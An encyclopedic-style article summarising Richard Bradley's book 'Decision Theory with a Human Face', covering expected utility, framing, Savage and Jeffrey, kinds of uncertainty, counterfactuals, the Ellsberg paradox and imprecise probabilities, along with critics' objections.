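# Richard Bradley's Decision Theory with a Human Face: rational choice for limited agents

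## What the book sets out to do, and how to frame a decision

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose between courses of action when they are unsure how things will turn out. Its descriptive branch is meant to explain the choices people actually make, and its normative branch is about how they should choose. The dominant normative theory is Bayesian decision theory, which represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and her desires as utilities (numbers for how good each outcome would be). Its central principle is that she should maximise expected utility, which means picking the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility when each is weighted by its probability.

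In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Richard Bradley tries to extend this theory to agents with ordinary human limits. Bradley is a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and the book grew out of the doctoral dissertation he wrote under the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey and two other supervisors. Its title echoes Jeffrey's paper "Bayesianism with a human face".

Two claims motivate Bradley's (2015) draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. The first is that Bayesian theory is essentially right about what rationality requires of "unbounded" agents, who know all their options and every relevant possibility, and can judge precisely how probable and desirable each possibility is. The second is that real people are often not in this position. He thinks the theory is inapplicable in those cases, rather than false.

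In the published *Introduction*, Bradley (2017) describes an unbounded agent as one who meets three demanding conditions. Her attitudes are all consistent with one another. She is logically omniscient, so she believes every logical truth and accepts everything that follows from what she believes. She is also maximally opinionated, which means she has a precise belief, desire and preference about every prospect under consideration. A prospect is anything an agent can believe, desire or prefer, expressed as a proposition. A bounded agent has limited time, information and capacity to reason, and she may lack opinions on some matters and be unaware of others. Bradley does not regard all of these limits as failings, since rationality surely doesn't require anyone to have an opinion about everything.

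Bradley wants "a normative theory of rationality for the bounded", whereas psychologists and behavioural economists who study people with limited powers of reasoning mostly want to find out how those people actually judge and choose. The economist Herbert Simon, who wrote the classic works on bounded rationality, took up both the descriptive and the normative question. Bradley describes his own book as complementary to Simon's work but much further from the details of cognitive mechanisms. The book's principles require only consistency, so they rule out certain combinations of beliefs, desires and choices without prescribing particular beliefs or values.

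The book has four parts. Part I sets out Bayesian theory and its foundations. Part II builds a richer version of Jeffrey's theory that allows for judgements about what would happen if something were the case, and Part III applies it to action and learning. Part IV drops the idealisations. Timothy Luke Williamson (2019), in *Decision theory (and a little of that human touch)*, called the book "a major work". Seamus Bradley's review for the BJPS Review of Books praised the theory's generality but admitted to having no intuitions about many of its axioms. William Peden (2020), in *Philosophy in Review*, recommended the book strongly but complained that a theory so permissive about belief gives little guidance. The journal *Synthese* has since devoted a collection of nine articles to the book, *Decision-Making and Hypothetical Reasoning*.

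### Expected utility on the way to an appointment

Bradley's first example is a person with an appointment to keep. If she walks, she will arrive a little late. If she takes the bus she will arrive early in light traffic, but very late in heavy traffic. Taking the bus and walking are her options. Heavy and light traffic are the states of the world, meaning the features of her surroundings that settle what each option leads to. What it leads to (arriving early with a ticket to pay for, say) is a consequence. Bradley gives the consequences these utilities, and supposes that heavy traffic has a probability of one half:

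| Option | Heavy traffic (0.5) | Light traffic (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The bus scores (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = −0.5, and walking scores −1 in any traffic, so she should take the bus. But this depends on the chance of heavy traffic. If that chance is p, the bus scores −2p + (1 − p), or 1 − 3p. This equals −1 when p is two thirds, and if p is higher, she should walk.

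### Choosing a frame

Before she can do any of this arithmetic, the traveller has to decide what goes in the table, such as whether to list traffic, the weather or the chance of a breakdown. Bayesian theory offers little help with this, because it applies only once the agent has laid the problem out. A table of states isn't always the natural layout. Bradley borrows a point from the philosopher John Broome, who notes that whether it is good to order a cold beer depends on who drinks it and at what time of day. A table of people and times may therefore work better.

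Bradley judges a frame by how much it helps the agent decide both well and efficiently, two aims that conflict. A person who does not consider rain when deciding whether to carry an umbrella may well choose badly, but if she tried to list and evaluate every feature of the world, she would run out of time before choosing anything. How much effort is worth spending depends on what is at stake.

An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to pick out the relevant features of her situation. For Bradley, a feature is relevant to the extent that the comparison between the options is sensitive to the probability or utility she might reasonably give it. Her decision depends on the probability of rain, but not on the probability of a dust storm on Mars. It depends on how much she minds getting wet, but not on how much she minds going hungry, because carrying an umbrella has no effect on hunger.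 A good frame also uses judgements she is able to make. If she has no idea how likely rain is, and no way of finding out, there is little point in framing the decision in terms of rain.

Good frames therefore differ between people and between occasions, so Bradley wants a decision theory to be "representation tolerant", meaning that it should apply to a problem under whatever description the decision maker finds useful. He treats this as a serious test, and the standard theory does poorly on it.

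### Savage's demands

The standard theory comes from *The Foundations of Statistics*, a 1954 book by the American statistician Leonard Savage. Savage divides a decision problem into states, consequences and acts, and treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The theory works only if three conditions hold. An act and a state together must determine exactly which consequence follows. The states must not depend, causally or probabilistically, on which act the agent chooses. And a consequence must be equally desirable whatever state it occurs in and whatever act brings it about.

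These conditions matter in ordinary decisions, such as whether to buy health insurance. Suppose the states are good health and poor health. With a policy, the buyer gets her full income minus the payments if she stays well, and a reduced income plus a payout if she falls ill. Without one, she gets her full income if she stays well and only the reduced income if she falls ill. These outcomes are all amounts of money, but money may be worth more to her when she is ill, because she has to pay for things she used to do for herself, or less, because she enjoys it less. Either way, the same income has a different value in different states, which violates an assumption of Savage's theory.

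Savage requires consequences and states to be logically independent, so the buyer can't solve this problem by adding her health to the consequence, as in "reduced income, policy payments, poor health". She would instead have to describe everything that makes health matter to the value of her income, such as the help she could expect from family and friends, the services available from government or charities, and her state of mind. But the more finely she describes the consequences, the harder it is to say which one would result from buying the policy in a given state. Coarse descriptions make that easy, but then the value of a consequence varies from state to state.

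Buying the policy can also change the probability of poor health, because people with insurance sometimes take less care of themselves, a problem insurers call moral hazard. To make the states independent of the act again, she would have to replace "good health" and "poor health" with the genetic, environmental and historical factors that link insurance to health. Bradley grants that an agent can often meet each of Savage's demands on its own, but he thinks it is hard to meet them all together.

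Savage knew that nobody describes the world in full detail. He allowed for "small-world" problems, which use coarse descriptions, provided that the coarse version shares enough of the properties of the detailed one. Those properties include that states don't depend on acts and that a consequence's value doesn't depend on the state. The simple insurance table can lack both.

### Jeffrey's alternative

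Jeffrey's theory, which he developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, drops these demands. Its main change is to make propositions the objects of all the agent's attitudes. Savage's agent has beliefs about states and desires about consequences, as if these were different sorts of thing. But as Bradley points out, rain is a state of the world to a farmer and a consequence to a shaman who performs rain dances. In Jeffrey's theory, "it will rain" is a proposition that an agent can both believe and desire to some degree. An act is also a proposition, which the agent can make true at will.

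Jeffrey's measure of how good it would be, by the agent's lights, for a prospect to be true is its desirability, V. For an act A and a set of states S, exactly one of which must obtain, the formula is:

V(A) = the sum, over the states S, of V(A and S) × P(S given A)

Both factors in the formula depend on the act. V(A and S) is the desirability of doing A in state S, so the value of money in sickness can differ from its value in health. P(S given A) is the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act, so the formula also allows for moral hazard, where the act changes the probability of the state. The agent does not need to know exactly what would follow from the act in each state, as long as she has probabilities for the possible consequences.

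Taking moral hazard into account can change her decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the desirability of buying the policy is 8 if she stays well and 4 if she falls ill, and the desirability of going without is 10 if she stays well and −10 if she falls ill. Suppose her chance of illness is 0.2 with the policy and 0.1 without it, because she would take more care if uninsured. Then buying scores (8 × 0.8) + (4 × 0.2) = 7.2, and going without scores (10 × 0.9) + (−10 × 0.1) = 8, so she should go without. If she ignored moral hazard and used 0.2 for both options, going without would score only 6 and she would buy the policy.

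In the bus example, one passenger's choice doesn't affect the traffic, so Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer as before. In general, it reduces to Savage's theory whenever states are independent of acts and the value of consequences is independent of states. This is a strong argument for Bradley's choice of starting point, because he loses nothing where Savage's theory works and asks much less of the agent elsewhere. The framework has critics, including Mongin and Baccelli (2021) in *Expected utility theory, Jeffrey's decision theory, and the paradoxes*, and Bradley accepts that there is real controversy over whether Jeffrey's conception of acts captures everything that matters in a decision.

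### Four kinds of uncertainty

Savage's table also allows for only one kind of uncertainty, about which state is the actual one. Bradley calls this empirical or factual uncertainty, and it can be mild or severe. A person waiting for a friend may lack only the exact departure time and the traffic report, so she can still give reasonable probabilities to different arrival times. Her uncertainty is more severe if she doesn't know whether the friend has set out, or even means to come. Uncertainty that is too severe for an agent to settle on one precise probability is known as ambiguity.

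Option uncertainty is uncertainty about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way. She may be certain that it will rain and still not know whether taking an umbrella would keep her dry, since it might have holes or the wind might turn it inside out. Decision theorists usually respond by adding the wind and the condition of the umbrella to the description of the state. Bradley doubts that this always works. Some processes may be truly random, in which case no description of the state would settle the result, and even in a deterministic world the agent may be unable to list all the conditions that matter. She could describe the consequence more vaguely, as "having an umbrella to hold up", but then she would be unsure how good that consequence is. Or she could follow Jeffrey and directly estimate how likely she is to stay dry if she takes the umbrella.

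An agent faces evaluative uncertainty when she doesn't know how much value to place on something. Someone might know every specification of the latest Porsche and the latest Ferrari and still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety. Many decision theorists have no place for this uncertainty, because they think an agent's preferences determine what is valuable for her, so she can't be wrong about it. Bradley disagrees, since a person torn between helping a friend and furthering her own interests is usually trying to work out what she *should* prefer rather than what she does prefer.

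Modal uncertainty is uncertainty about what is possible at all. Bradley's example is a businessman considering an investment whose return depends on technologies nobody has thought of yet. He can't list all the states because he is unaware of some of them, though he may well suspect they exist. He could add a catch-all state, "something else happens", but he would have no idea what his investment would be worth in that state and no basis for giving the state a probability. Bradley considers this the most difficult challenge for Bayesian theory, since the best option among the possibilities an agent has thought of may prove disastrous if an unforeseen one occurs.

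Bradley and Drechsler (2013) conclude in *Types of uncertainty* that an agent cannot turn the other three kinds of uncertainty into factual uncertainty without making the factual uncertainty more severe. The catch-all state illustrates this, because it completes the businessman's list of states but has no probability.

### From preference to choice

Bradley splits the advice to maximise expected utility into two principles. The first, the Rationality Hypothesis, is that an agent should prefer one prospect to another exactly when she expects more benefit from the first being true, given her own degrees of belief and desire. The second, the Choice Principle, is that she should choose an option that she most prefers among those available.

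Both principles take her attitudes as given. Bradley argues that at the moment of choice she has only the judgements she has reached, and the most anyone can ask is that she act consistently on them. This can look too lenient, because someone who mistakes vinegar for wine and drinks it has done what she most preferred, even though it went badly. Others can still say that her judgements were wrong, or that she should have done more to improve them, but Bradley doesn't count being wrong as a form of irrationality.

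In *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, Thoma (2019) accepts for the sake of argument Bradley's view that rationality depends only on what is in the agent's mind. Bradley understands preferences as all-things-considered judgements about which prospects are more desirable. But Thoma reads him as holding that preferences are the only attitudes that directly constrain rational choice, and she thinks this is false.

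The first argument is about framing. Suppose a person believes that it may rain and regards rain as highly relevant to whether she should take an umbrella, but leaves it out of her deliberation. Her preferences within that frame may be consistent, and she may act on them, but her choice will still be irrational unless she gets lucky. She has broken a norm about judging what is relevant, and such a judgement is not a preference between prospects. It is also not easy to reduce relevance to preference. She could find out whether rain matters by working out her preferences in the more detailed frame, but then she would have spent the effort that the simpler frame was supposed to save.

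Thoma's other argument is about properties. A boat buyer may like mahogany for its looks, yet think it would be bad to own a mahogany boat because nearly all of them would bankrupt her. Mahogany still counts in favour of any particular boat made of it. Her overall preference between two boats should rest on such partial attitudes, and Thoma thinks they also constrain her choice directly. If every property she cares about favours one boat and she buys the other, she has chosen irrationally, whether she misjudged which was better or never formed an overall judgement. Thoma therefore proposes that a preference should track the judgement an agent would reach by reasoning ideally from her own reasons, whatever judgement she has actually made.

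Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, agrees with much of this but denies ever claiming that only preferences constrain choice. The Choice Principle applies to the options an agent believes she has, and her preferences among them may depend on how she conceives of them. In his view, the principle therefore needs to be supplemented with an account of good framing, but there is no reason to give it up. He also argues that attitudes to propositions can take the place of attitudes to properties. A liking for sweetness in pears is an attitude to the proposition that pears are sweet. If the pear in front of her is also discoloured, the relevant attitude is her attitude to fruit that is both sweet and discoloured. If she buys the worse boat because she prefers it, her preference fails to reflect her other attitudes, which is already a breach of rationality.

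This is a good answer on framing, and Bradley and Thoma mostly disagree about where to locate the error in the mistaken preference. The answer is less satisfying for the buyer who has formed no preference between the boats, because the Choice Principle then has no preference to apply to. Thoma thinks the buyer's reasons already settle what she should do. On the view Thoma attributes to Bradley, the buyer's preferences are incomplete until she makes up her mind, and bounded agents will often be in that position.

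## Evaluating options by supposing them carried out

Once an agent has framed a decision, she has to judge how good each option is. A natural way to do this is to suppose that she has taken the option and ask what things would then be like. Supposing something means taking it as true for the sake of judgement. She can suppose that it is in fact true, as when she asks what to expect if it is raining outside (evidential supposition), or she can suppose that someone brought it about and ask what would happen (counterfactual supposition).

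Richard Bradley distinguishes two ways supposition can enter an agent's preferences, using an example that Seamus Bradley quotes in his review. A man would prefer it to be true that, if a bully confronted him, he would act bravely rather than run away. But he predicts that if a bully did confront him, he would prefer to run. The first is a preference about conditionals, since he is comparing two "if" statements about himself from his present standpoint. The second is a conditional preference, which he holds only on the supposition that the bully is there. He can have both, since a person can wish to be braver than he expects to be.

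### Desirability given a supposition

For evidential supposition, Bradley measures the conditional desirability of B, on the supposition that A is true, as follows:

V(B given A) = V(A and B) − V(A)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that getting wet in the rain has a desirability of −5, staying dry in the rain has a desirability of +1, and the two are equally likely if it rains. The desirability of rain is then their average, −2. Given rain, the conditional desirability of getting wet is −5 − (−2) = −3, and that of staying dry is 1 − (−2) = +3. These values measure how much better or worse each result would be than what the agent should expect once it is raining, so they leave out how bad the rain itself is.

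The formula therefore gives rain a desirability of zero once the agent supposes rain, because V(rain and rain) − V(rain) = 0. Bradley intends this result because he thinks an agent judges everything else relative to what she supposes, so the supposition's own value should not count. Similarly, the conditional probability of getting wet given rain is P(rain and wet) divided by P(rain), which contains no information about how likely rain was, and rain itself has a probability of one given rain.

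The philosopher James Joyce, whose work on causal decision theory strongly influenced the book, thinks an event can still be good or bad when we suppose it will happen. He prefers an absolute measure, which gives the desirability of the whole state of affairs in which both the supposition and the prospect being evaluated are true. In the example, on the supposition of rain, getting wet would keep its value of −5 and rain would keep its value of −2. Bradley accepts that this measure makes sense and may be useful, but he finds it odd that Joyce combines it with the usual relative measure of probability.

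Joyce's main argument is that choice requires comparisons across suppositions. In his example, an agent is choosing between birding and surfing, and doesn't know whether her friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce thinks she has to compare how good it would be for the friend to bring binoculars if she chose birding with how good it would be if she chose surfing. Bradley replies that she only needs the desirability of each complete outcome, such as "birding with binoculars", judged from her present point of view:

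| Option | Friend brings binoculars | Friend brings wetsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Birding | 6 | 1 |
| Surfing | 0 | 10 |

These numbers are also invented. If the probability of binoculars is 0.7 whichever option she supposes, birding scores (6 × 0.7) + (1 × 0.3) = 4.5 and surfing scores (0 × 0.7) + (10 × 0.3) = 3. She should therefore go birding, and she has worked this out without comparing anything across suppositions.

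Joyce's theory produces the same scores, so this part of the dispute is about what the scores measure. Joyce thinks they measure how good the status quo would be under two different suppositions, while Bradley thinks they measure how good two different situations are from a single standpoint. Bradley grants that people can also compare conditional desirabilities across suppositions, by calculating each with his formula and seeing which is greater. He denies only that such comparisons can be the foundation for numerical desirabilities, because he thinks an agent needs at least rough numbers before she can make them.

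This is a convincing answer to the argument from choice, but it doesn't address the intuition that a disaster is still bad when we suppose that it has happened. It also shows that an agent can't use the relative measure to rank her options by supposing each one performed, because each then has a conditional desirability of zero.

### The choice rule

Bradley's rule is that an agent should choose the option with the greatest expected gain in desirability over the status quo, on the supposition that she performs it. For an option A with possible outcomes w, the quantity to maximise is:

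the sum, over the outcomes w, of V(w) × P(w on the supposition of A)

The status quo has a desirability of zero by convention, so each outcome's desirability is its gain or loss relative to the status quo. The rule doesn't specify which kind of supposition to use, and evidential and causal decision theory differ on this. Evidential theorists use evidential supposition, so an act's probable outcomes are those the agent would expect if she learned that she was going to perform it. Jeffrey's original theory works this way. Causal theorists use counterfactual supposition, so they count only what she would expect her act to cause.

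Evidential and counterfactual supposition can rank options differently when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Suppose that coffee is harmless, but that a certain gene makes people both fond of coffee and prone to heart disease. A woman values drinking coffee at 5 and heart disease at −100. She would put her probability of disease at 0.3 if she learned that she was going to drink coffee, and at 0.1 if she learned that she wasn't. On evidential supposition, coffee scores 5 − 30 = −25 and abstaining scores −10, so she should abstain. On counterfactual supposition, the probability of disease is the same either way, say 0.2, because abstaining can't change her genes. Coffee then scores 5 − 20 = −15 and abstaining scores −20, so she should drink it.

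Both calculations use the same values for coffee and disease. Joyce (2009), in *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*, argues more generally that the two theories can share an account of value, and that they differ over the epistemic perspective from which an agent should evaluate her acts. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, treat counterfactual supposition as central to causal decision theory and argue that conditional chance is the norm for such supposition. On this view, the objective chance of illness given that the woman drinks coffee should guide her confidence that she would fall ill if she drank it.

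Richard Bradley says that Joyce persuaded him that causal decision theory is correct, and the book derives a version of it. But the framework can accommodate both causal and evidential decision theory, which Seamus Bradley considers one of the best reasons to read the book. Defenders of the two theories can use the framework to restate their dispute as a disagreement about how to conceive of an act.

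### What would have happened

An agent who uses counterfactual supposition relies on beliefs such as "if I left later, I would miss the start of the show". In Bradley's example, someone wants to be first in line for a show but would rather finish dinner before leaving. It matters to her whether she can do both, so she wants to be right about what would happen if she left later. Bradley thinks this concern with being right is difficult to explain if conditionals are neither true nor false. Huttegger (2021) notes that Bradley's main extension of Jeffrey's framework is to add conditionals to the objects of an agent's attitudes.

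This requires an account of what makes a conditional true. In standard semantics, a possible world is a complete way things might be, and a proposition is the set of worlds at which it is true. Bradley replaces single worlds with ordered sets of worlds. The first is the actual world, the second is the world that would be actual if A were true, the third is the one that would be actual if B were true, and so on for every supposition under consideration. He calls the facts about these other worlds counterfacts.

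Suppose a woman has left her umbrella at home and is now soaked. In one possibility, the umbrella would have kept her dry; in another, the wind would have blown it inside out. The two possibilities agree on every actual fact and differ only in a counterfact, what would have happened if she had taken the umbrella. She can therefore know everything about the actual world and still give each a probability of one half. The theory uses ordinary probabilities in this way to represent option uncertainty, her uncertainty about what an act would lead to.

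The basic semantics puts no limits on how facts and counterfacts can combine. Bradley adds different restrictions for the two kinds of supposition, and from these he derives the different behaviour of indicative conditionals ("if she took the bus, she was late") and counterfactual ones ("if she had taken the bus, she would have been late"). He also derives a restricted version of Adams's thesis, the claim that a rational person's degree of belief in a conditional is her conditional probability. When someone rolls a fair die out of sight, for example, the probability of "if it landed even, it landed on six" should be one third. Most philosophers find the thesis plausible, but "triviality" proofs showed that, on standard assumptions, it can hold in full generality only for agents with very simple beliefs. Seamus Bradley reports that the book's restricted version avoids this problem.

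Conditionals also let Bradley recover Savage's theory as a special case. An act in Savage's sense, such as taking the bus, becomes a conjunction of conditionals, for example that the agent arrives very late if traffic is heavy and early if it is light. The expected utility formula then applies when the agent's preferences meet certain further conditions. Huttegger and Gerard Rothfus extend the approach to plans, which they treat as conditionals about what the agent will choose in each eventuality. Bradley reports their proof that an agent who picks the most desirable plan can permissibly carry it out at every later stage, provided these conditionals behave as indicative conditionals do in his semantics.

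### Do such facts exist?

The philosopher Alan Hájek admits that counterfacts are useful but denies that there is one for every conditional. He thinks most counterfactuals are false, including "If Sophie had gone to the parade, she would have seen Pedro dance". Sophie could have gone and missed him by standing in the wrong place, arriving at the wrong time or looking away as he danced. But she could also have gone and seen him, so by the same reasoning it is false that she would *not* have seen him.

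Bradley thinks this is a mistake. If Sophie had gone, she would either have seen Pedro dance or not, so one of the two statements must be true even though nobody knows which. He agrees with Hájek that nothing in the actual world settles which one is true, and takes this to support his view that counterfacts do. Our inability to discover these counterfacts isn't a decisive objection, because we also can't discover much of what is happening very far away or will happen in the distant future.

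The disputed step is from "she would have either seen him or not" to "either she would have seen him, or she would not have". If "would" means "in every relevant way of going to the parade", then Sophie either sees Pedro or doesn't in every such case, but she sees him in some and misses him in others. Someone who reads "would" this way can accept Bradley's premise and reject his conclusion, so the example alone can't settle the argument.

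Bradley relies more on what his theory can explain. He compares arguing over whether counterfacts exist to arguing over whether imaginary numbers do, and challenges opponents to produce a theory without counterfacts that accounts equally well for the role of conditionals in thought and choice. He also denies that his theory requires unusual metaphysical assumptions. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, answers Hájek by postulating primitive modal facts, which don't reduce to anything more basic. Bradley takes only possible worlds as primitive and constructs the ordered sets from them.

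The construction is easy, but it supplies every combination of worlds, including those in which Sophie sees Pedro and those in which she doesn't. Hájek questions whether anything makes one of these combinations the correct one. A referee suggested to Bradley that people might merely behave as if counterfacts existed. Bradley concedes that this would fit the evidence and might be metaphysically simpler, though it would require a more complicated psychology. This may be enough for decision theory, since an agent who thinks as if there were counterfacts can still give them probabilities and choose accordingly.

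### Ellsberg's urn

Bradley also uses his enlarged set of prospects to defend expected utility against a famous problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the agent has to choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
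|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. If only money matters, no probabilities can justify both preferences. Preferring bet 1 implies that red is more probable than black, while preferring bet 4 implies that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and so that black is more probable than red. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which a result that two options share should not affect which is better. Bets 1 and 2 pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do bets 3 and 4. If we ignore the yellow column, bet 3 is identical to bet 1, and bet 4 to bet 2.

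Ellsberg thought people make these choices because they dislike ambiguity. They know that bet 1 has a one-third chance of winning and bet 4 a two-thirds chance, but they don't know the chances for bets 2 and 3. Most theorists have concluded either that the choices are irrational or that Savage's theory is wrong. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (2015), Bradley argues instead that people care about both the money and their chances of winning it.

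He simplifies the urn to three balls, one of them red and the other two black or yellow. There are then three possible urns, and each bet has a definite chance of winning with each one:

| Bet | Two black | One black, one yellow | Two yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose the agent thinks the three urns are equally likely. If she values chances in proportion to their size, bets 1 and 2 are equally good, and so are bets 3 and 4. But she may value an increase from no chance to one third more than one from one third to two thirds, and value that more than one from two thirds to certainty. If U(x) is the value she gives to a chance of x, then U(1/3) is greater than the average of U(0) and U(2/3), and U(2/3) is greater than the average of U(1/3) and U(1).

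For illustration, suppose the values of the four chances are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Bet 1 is worth 0.5, while bet 2 is worth (0.8 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.43. Bet 4 is worth 0.8, while bet 3 is worth (0.5 + 0.8 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.77. An agent with these values who maximises expected utility will make the usual choices.

The sure-thing principle also survives, because the bets no longer have the same consequence when the ball is yellow. Suppose the urn has two yellow balls and someone draws one of them. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing, but bet 1 had a one-third chance of winning and bet 2 had none. If this difference matters to the agent, a full description of the consequences has to include it.

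Bradley's approach requires giving up a central claim of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choices with known chances. On their theory, a one-third chance of a good is worth exactly a third as much as the good. Bradley thinks this is false anyway. A mountain climber may find a climb worthless without some risk of injury but refuse one that is too dangerous, so the value she places on the risk doesn't simply rise or fall with its size. He adds that an agent can still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms about preferences between lotteries. He rejects only the further assumption that their utility function measures how strongly she prefers one lottery to another.

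Experiments with losses provide some evidence for his explanation. If people simply disliked missing information, they would also avoid the ambiguous bets when the prizes are replaced by losses of $100. But the few experiments Bradley cites mostly found that people avoid ambiguity for gains and seek it for losses. His account can explain this reversal if people value chances of losses differently from chances of gains, as they do with losses and gains of money. However, he doesn't derive the reversal from the account alone, and he describes the data as sparse.

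### Mongin and Baccelli's objections

Defenders of expected utility theory might explain away any violation if they can redescribe the outcomes however they like. Mongin and Baccelli complain that such redescriptions often save the theory only trivially. If no two bets ever share a result, the sure-thing principle can't be violated, but it doesn't help explain anyone's choices. Bradley's account of the urn can meet this objection, because the diminishing value of chances does imply the usual choices if the urns are equally likely. Bradley also points out that a concern for chances would explain, for example, why people care about fair procedures and value success at tasks they were likely to fail.

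Mongin and Baccelli also propose a different redescription, which adds to each result the chance of drawing a ball of that colour from that urn. With two yellow balls in the urn, the chance of drawing yellow is two thirds whichever bet the agent has taken. Bets 1 and 2 therefore share a result again, as do bets 3 and 4, so the usual choices again violate the sure-thing principle. Mongin and Baccelli consider this description more natural because the added information concerns only the draw in question, whereas the chance of winning depends on what the bet would have paid for other colours. Bradley replies that people have no reason to care about the chance of a colour except that money depends on it, so this description leaves out what may matter to them.

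This is the stronger position if descriptions of consequences are meant to record what the agent cares about. But Bradley agrees with his critics that redescription needs limits. He thinks it should rest on general claims about what matters to people that also help explain and predict their choices in other situations. In his view, a concern for how one's income compares with other people's passes this test, but he is undecided about feelings of regret. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would impose no substantial limits. He denies that this makes redescription unsystematic, since a theory can, for example, treat each outcome as everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act.

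Mongin and Baccelli also criticize Jeffrey's framework itself. Bolker's theorem, which supports the framework, derives probabilities and desirabilities from an agent's preferences. But it requires an "atomless" set of propositions, in which every proposition other than a contradiction divides into more specific ones without end. "It will rain" divides into "it will rain before noon" and "it will rain only after noon", and each of these divides again. The theorem also requires the agent to have preferences over all of these propositions and gives none of them a probability of zero. These are strange requirements for a theory of agents with limited time and imagination.

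Even then, the agent's preferences don't fix her beliefs. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of −2. Under Bolker's theorem, the same preferences can also fit a probability of 0.24 and a desirability of −2.5, as long as all her other probabilities and desirabilities change to match. Savage's formula needs a unique probability for each state, so Mongin and Baccelli doubt that Bradley can recover the formula from this starting point. The book mainly relies on a theorem of Joyce's that solves the problem by also using the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable. Mongin and Baccelli regard this as a break with the main tradition in decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. Bradley agrees, but says he could instead have used a theorem of the traditional kind that he has proved for an enriched version of Jeffrey's theory.

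Bradley concedes more on the atomless propositions, agreeing that they seem to be in tension with a theory for bounded agents, especially when the agent must have complete preferences. He says this is part of why he wants a theory that allows incomplete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences wouldn't have to compare endlessly many propositions, but the underlying set of propositions would be no smaller. According to Mongin and Baccelli, the versions of Bolker's theorem for finite sets don't establish how far an agent's preferences fix her probabilities and desirabilities.

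## Holding and revising opinions that are incomplete

Part IV of the book drops the requirement of complete preferences, along with the other idealisations behind the unbounded agent. In *Imprecise Bayesianism*, Bradley (2017) lists four idealisations: consistency, logical omniscience, maximal opinionation, and full awareness of the options, possible states of the world and possible consequences. All four are unrealistic, and he thinks everyone violates at least some of them most of the time.

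A standard can be worth aiming at even if nobody meets it, so the fact that people fall short doesn't alone count against a normative theory. Consistency is plausibly such a standard. Full awareness would usually be good to have, but as Peden notes, rationality hardly seems to require it. Nobody is irrational for failing to think of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Maximal opinionation doesn't even seem to be an ideal, because someone who knows nothing about a football match doesn't need a precise probability for the result. Bradley relaxes all four assumptions to some degree.

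### Gaps and inconsistencies

If an agent can have gaps in her opinions, a theory has to distinguish harmless gaps from harmful ones. Seamus Bradley reports that the book separates four failings, which differ in how serious they are:

- **Inconsistency:** she believes things that contradict each other.
- **Implicit inconsistency:** her beliefs entail a contradiction, but she doesn't believe the contradiction itself. For example, she believes that a shop opens every Monday, that today is Monday, and that the shop will stay shut today.
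- **Non-omniscience:** she fails to believe something that follows from her beliefs. She may believe that the shop opens every Monday and that today is Monday without having concluded that it will open today.
- **Non-extendability:** she can't fill the gaps in her opinions without becoming implicitly inconsistent.

To illustrate non-extendability, suppose a woman gives rain and snow a probability of 0.6 each and is certain that it won't do both. She has no opinion about whether it will do one or the other. She couldn't form one consistent with her existing opinions, because "rain or snow" would need a probability of 1.2.

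In his draft, Bradley tries to base his theory of incomplete attitudes on "coherently extendable" preferences, which an agent could complete in at least one consistent way. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but hasn't compared tea with water, meets this condition because she could rank tea above water. She doesn't have to do so until she needs the comparison. The condition is much less demanding than completeness, although she may struggle to check it, since a conflict can be several steps of reasoning away from anything she has considered.

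### Imprecise beliefs

An agent's incomplete opinions can usually be completed in many ways, each corresponding to a precise assignment of probabilities and desirabilities. The theory represents her state of mind by the set of all permissible completions, an approach that *Revising incomplete attitudes* (2009) had already taken. Her definite judgements are those that hold in every completion in the set.

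Suppose, with invented numbers, that the functions in an agent's set assign rain probabilities ranging from 0.2 to 0.8. Carrying an umbrella would lower desirability for her by 2 units in any weather, and getting wet would lower it by 5. Her expected loss without the umbrella is then between 1 and 4, so carrying it is better on some functions and worse on others, and she has no preference. If getting wet would instead lower desirability by 12, her expected loss without the umbrella would be at least 2.4. Carrying it would then be better on every function, so she would prefer to carry it even though her belief about rain is just as imprecise.

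Imprecise beliefs also let the theory distinguish two states of mind that a single probability would conflate. An agent who knows that a coin is fair can represent her belief in heads by the interval [0.5, 0.5]. If the coin is visibly bent and she has never seen anyone toss it, her interval might be [0.2, 0.8]. Peden describes the narrow interval as equivocation and the wide one as ignorance. An agent who had to pick one number might well pick 0.5 for both coins, which would hide that she knows much more about the fair one.

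Bradley doesn't say how wide the interval for the bent coin has to be. Peden objects that the theory gives little guidance, because it permits a huge variety of beliefs on almost any evidence and also leaves the degree of precision to the agent's "subjective whim". With the same poor evidence, one person could hold [0.2, 0.8] and another exactly 0.9 without either breaking a rule.

His other objection questions whether the book is consistent. Conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule for learning, says that when an agent learns B, her new probability for A should equal her old probability for A given B. According to Peden, Bradley's argument for this rule seems to assume that she shouldn't change her conditional beliefs without a reason. Peden asks why such changes should be forbidden if she is allowed to make her opinions precise without a reason.

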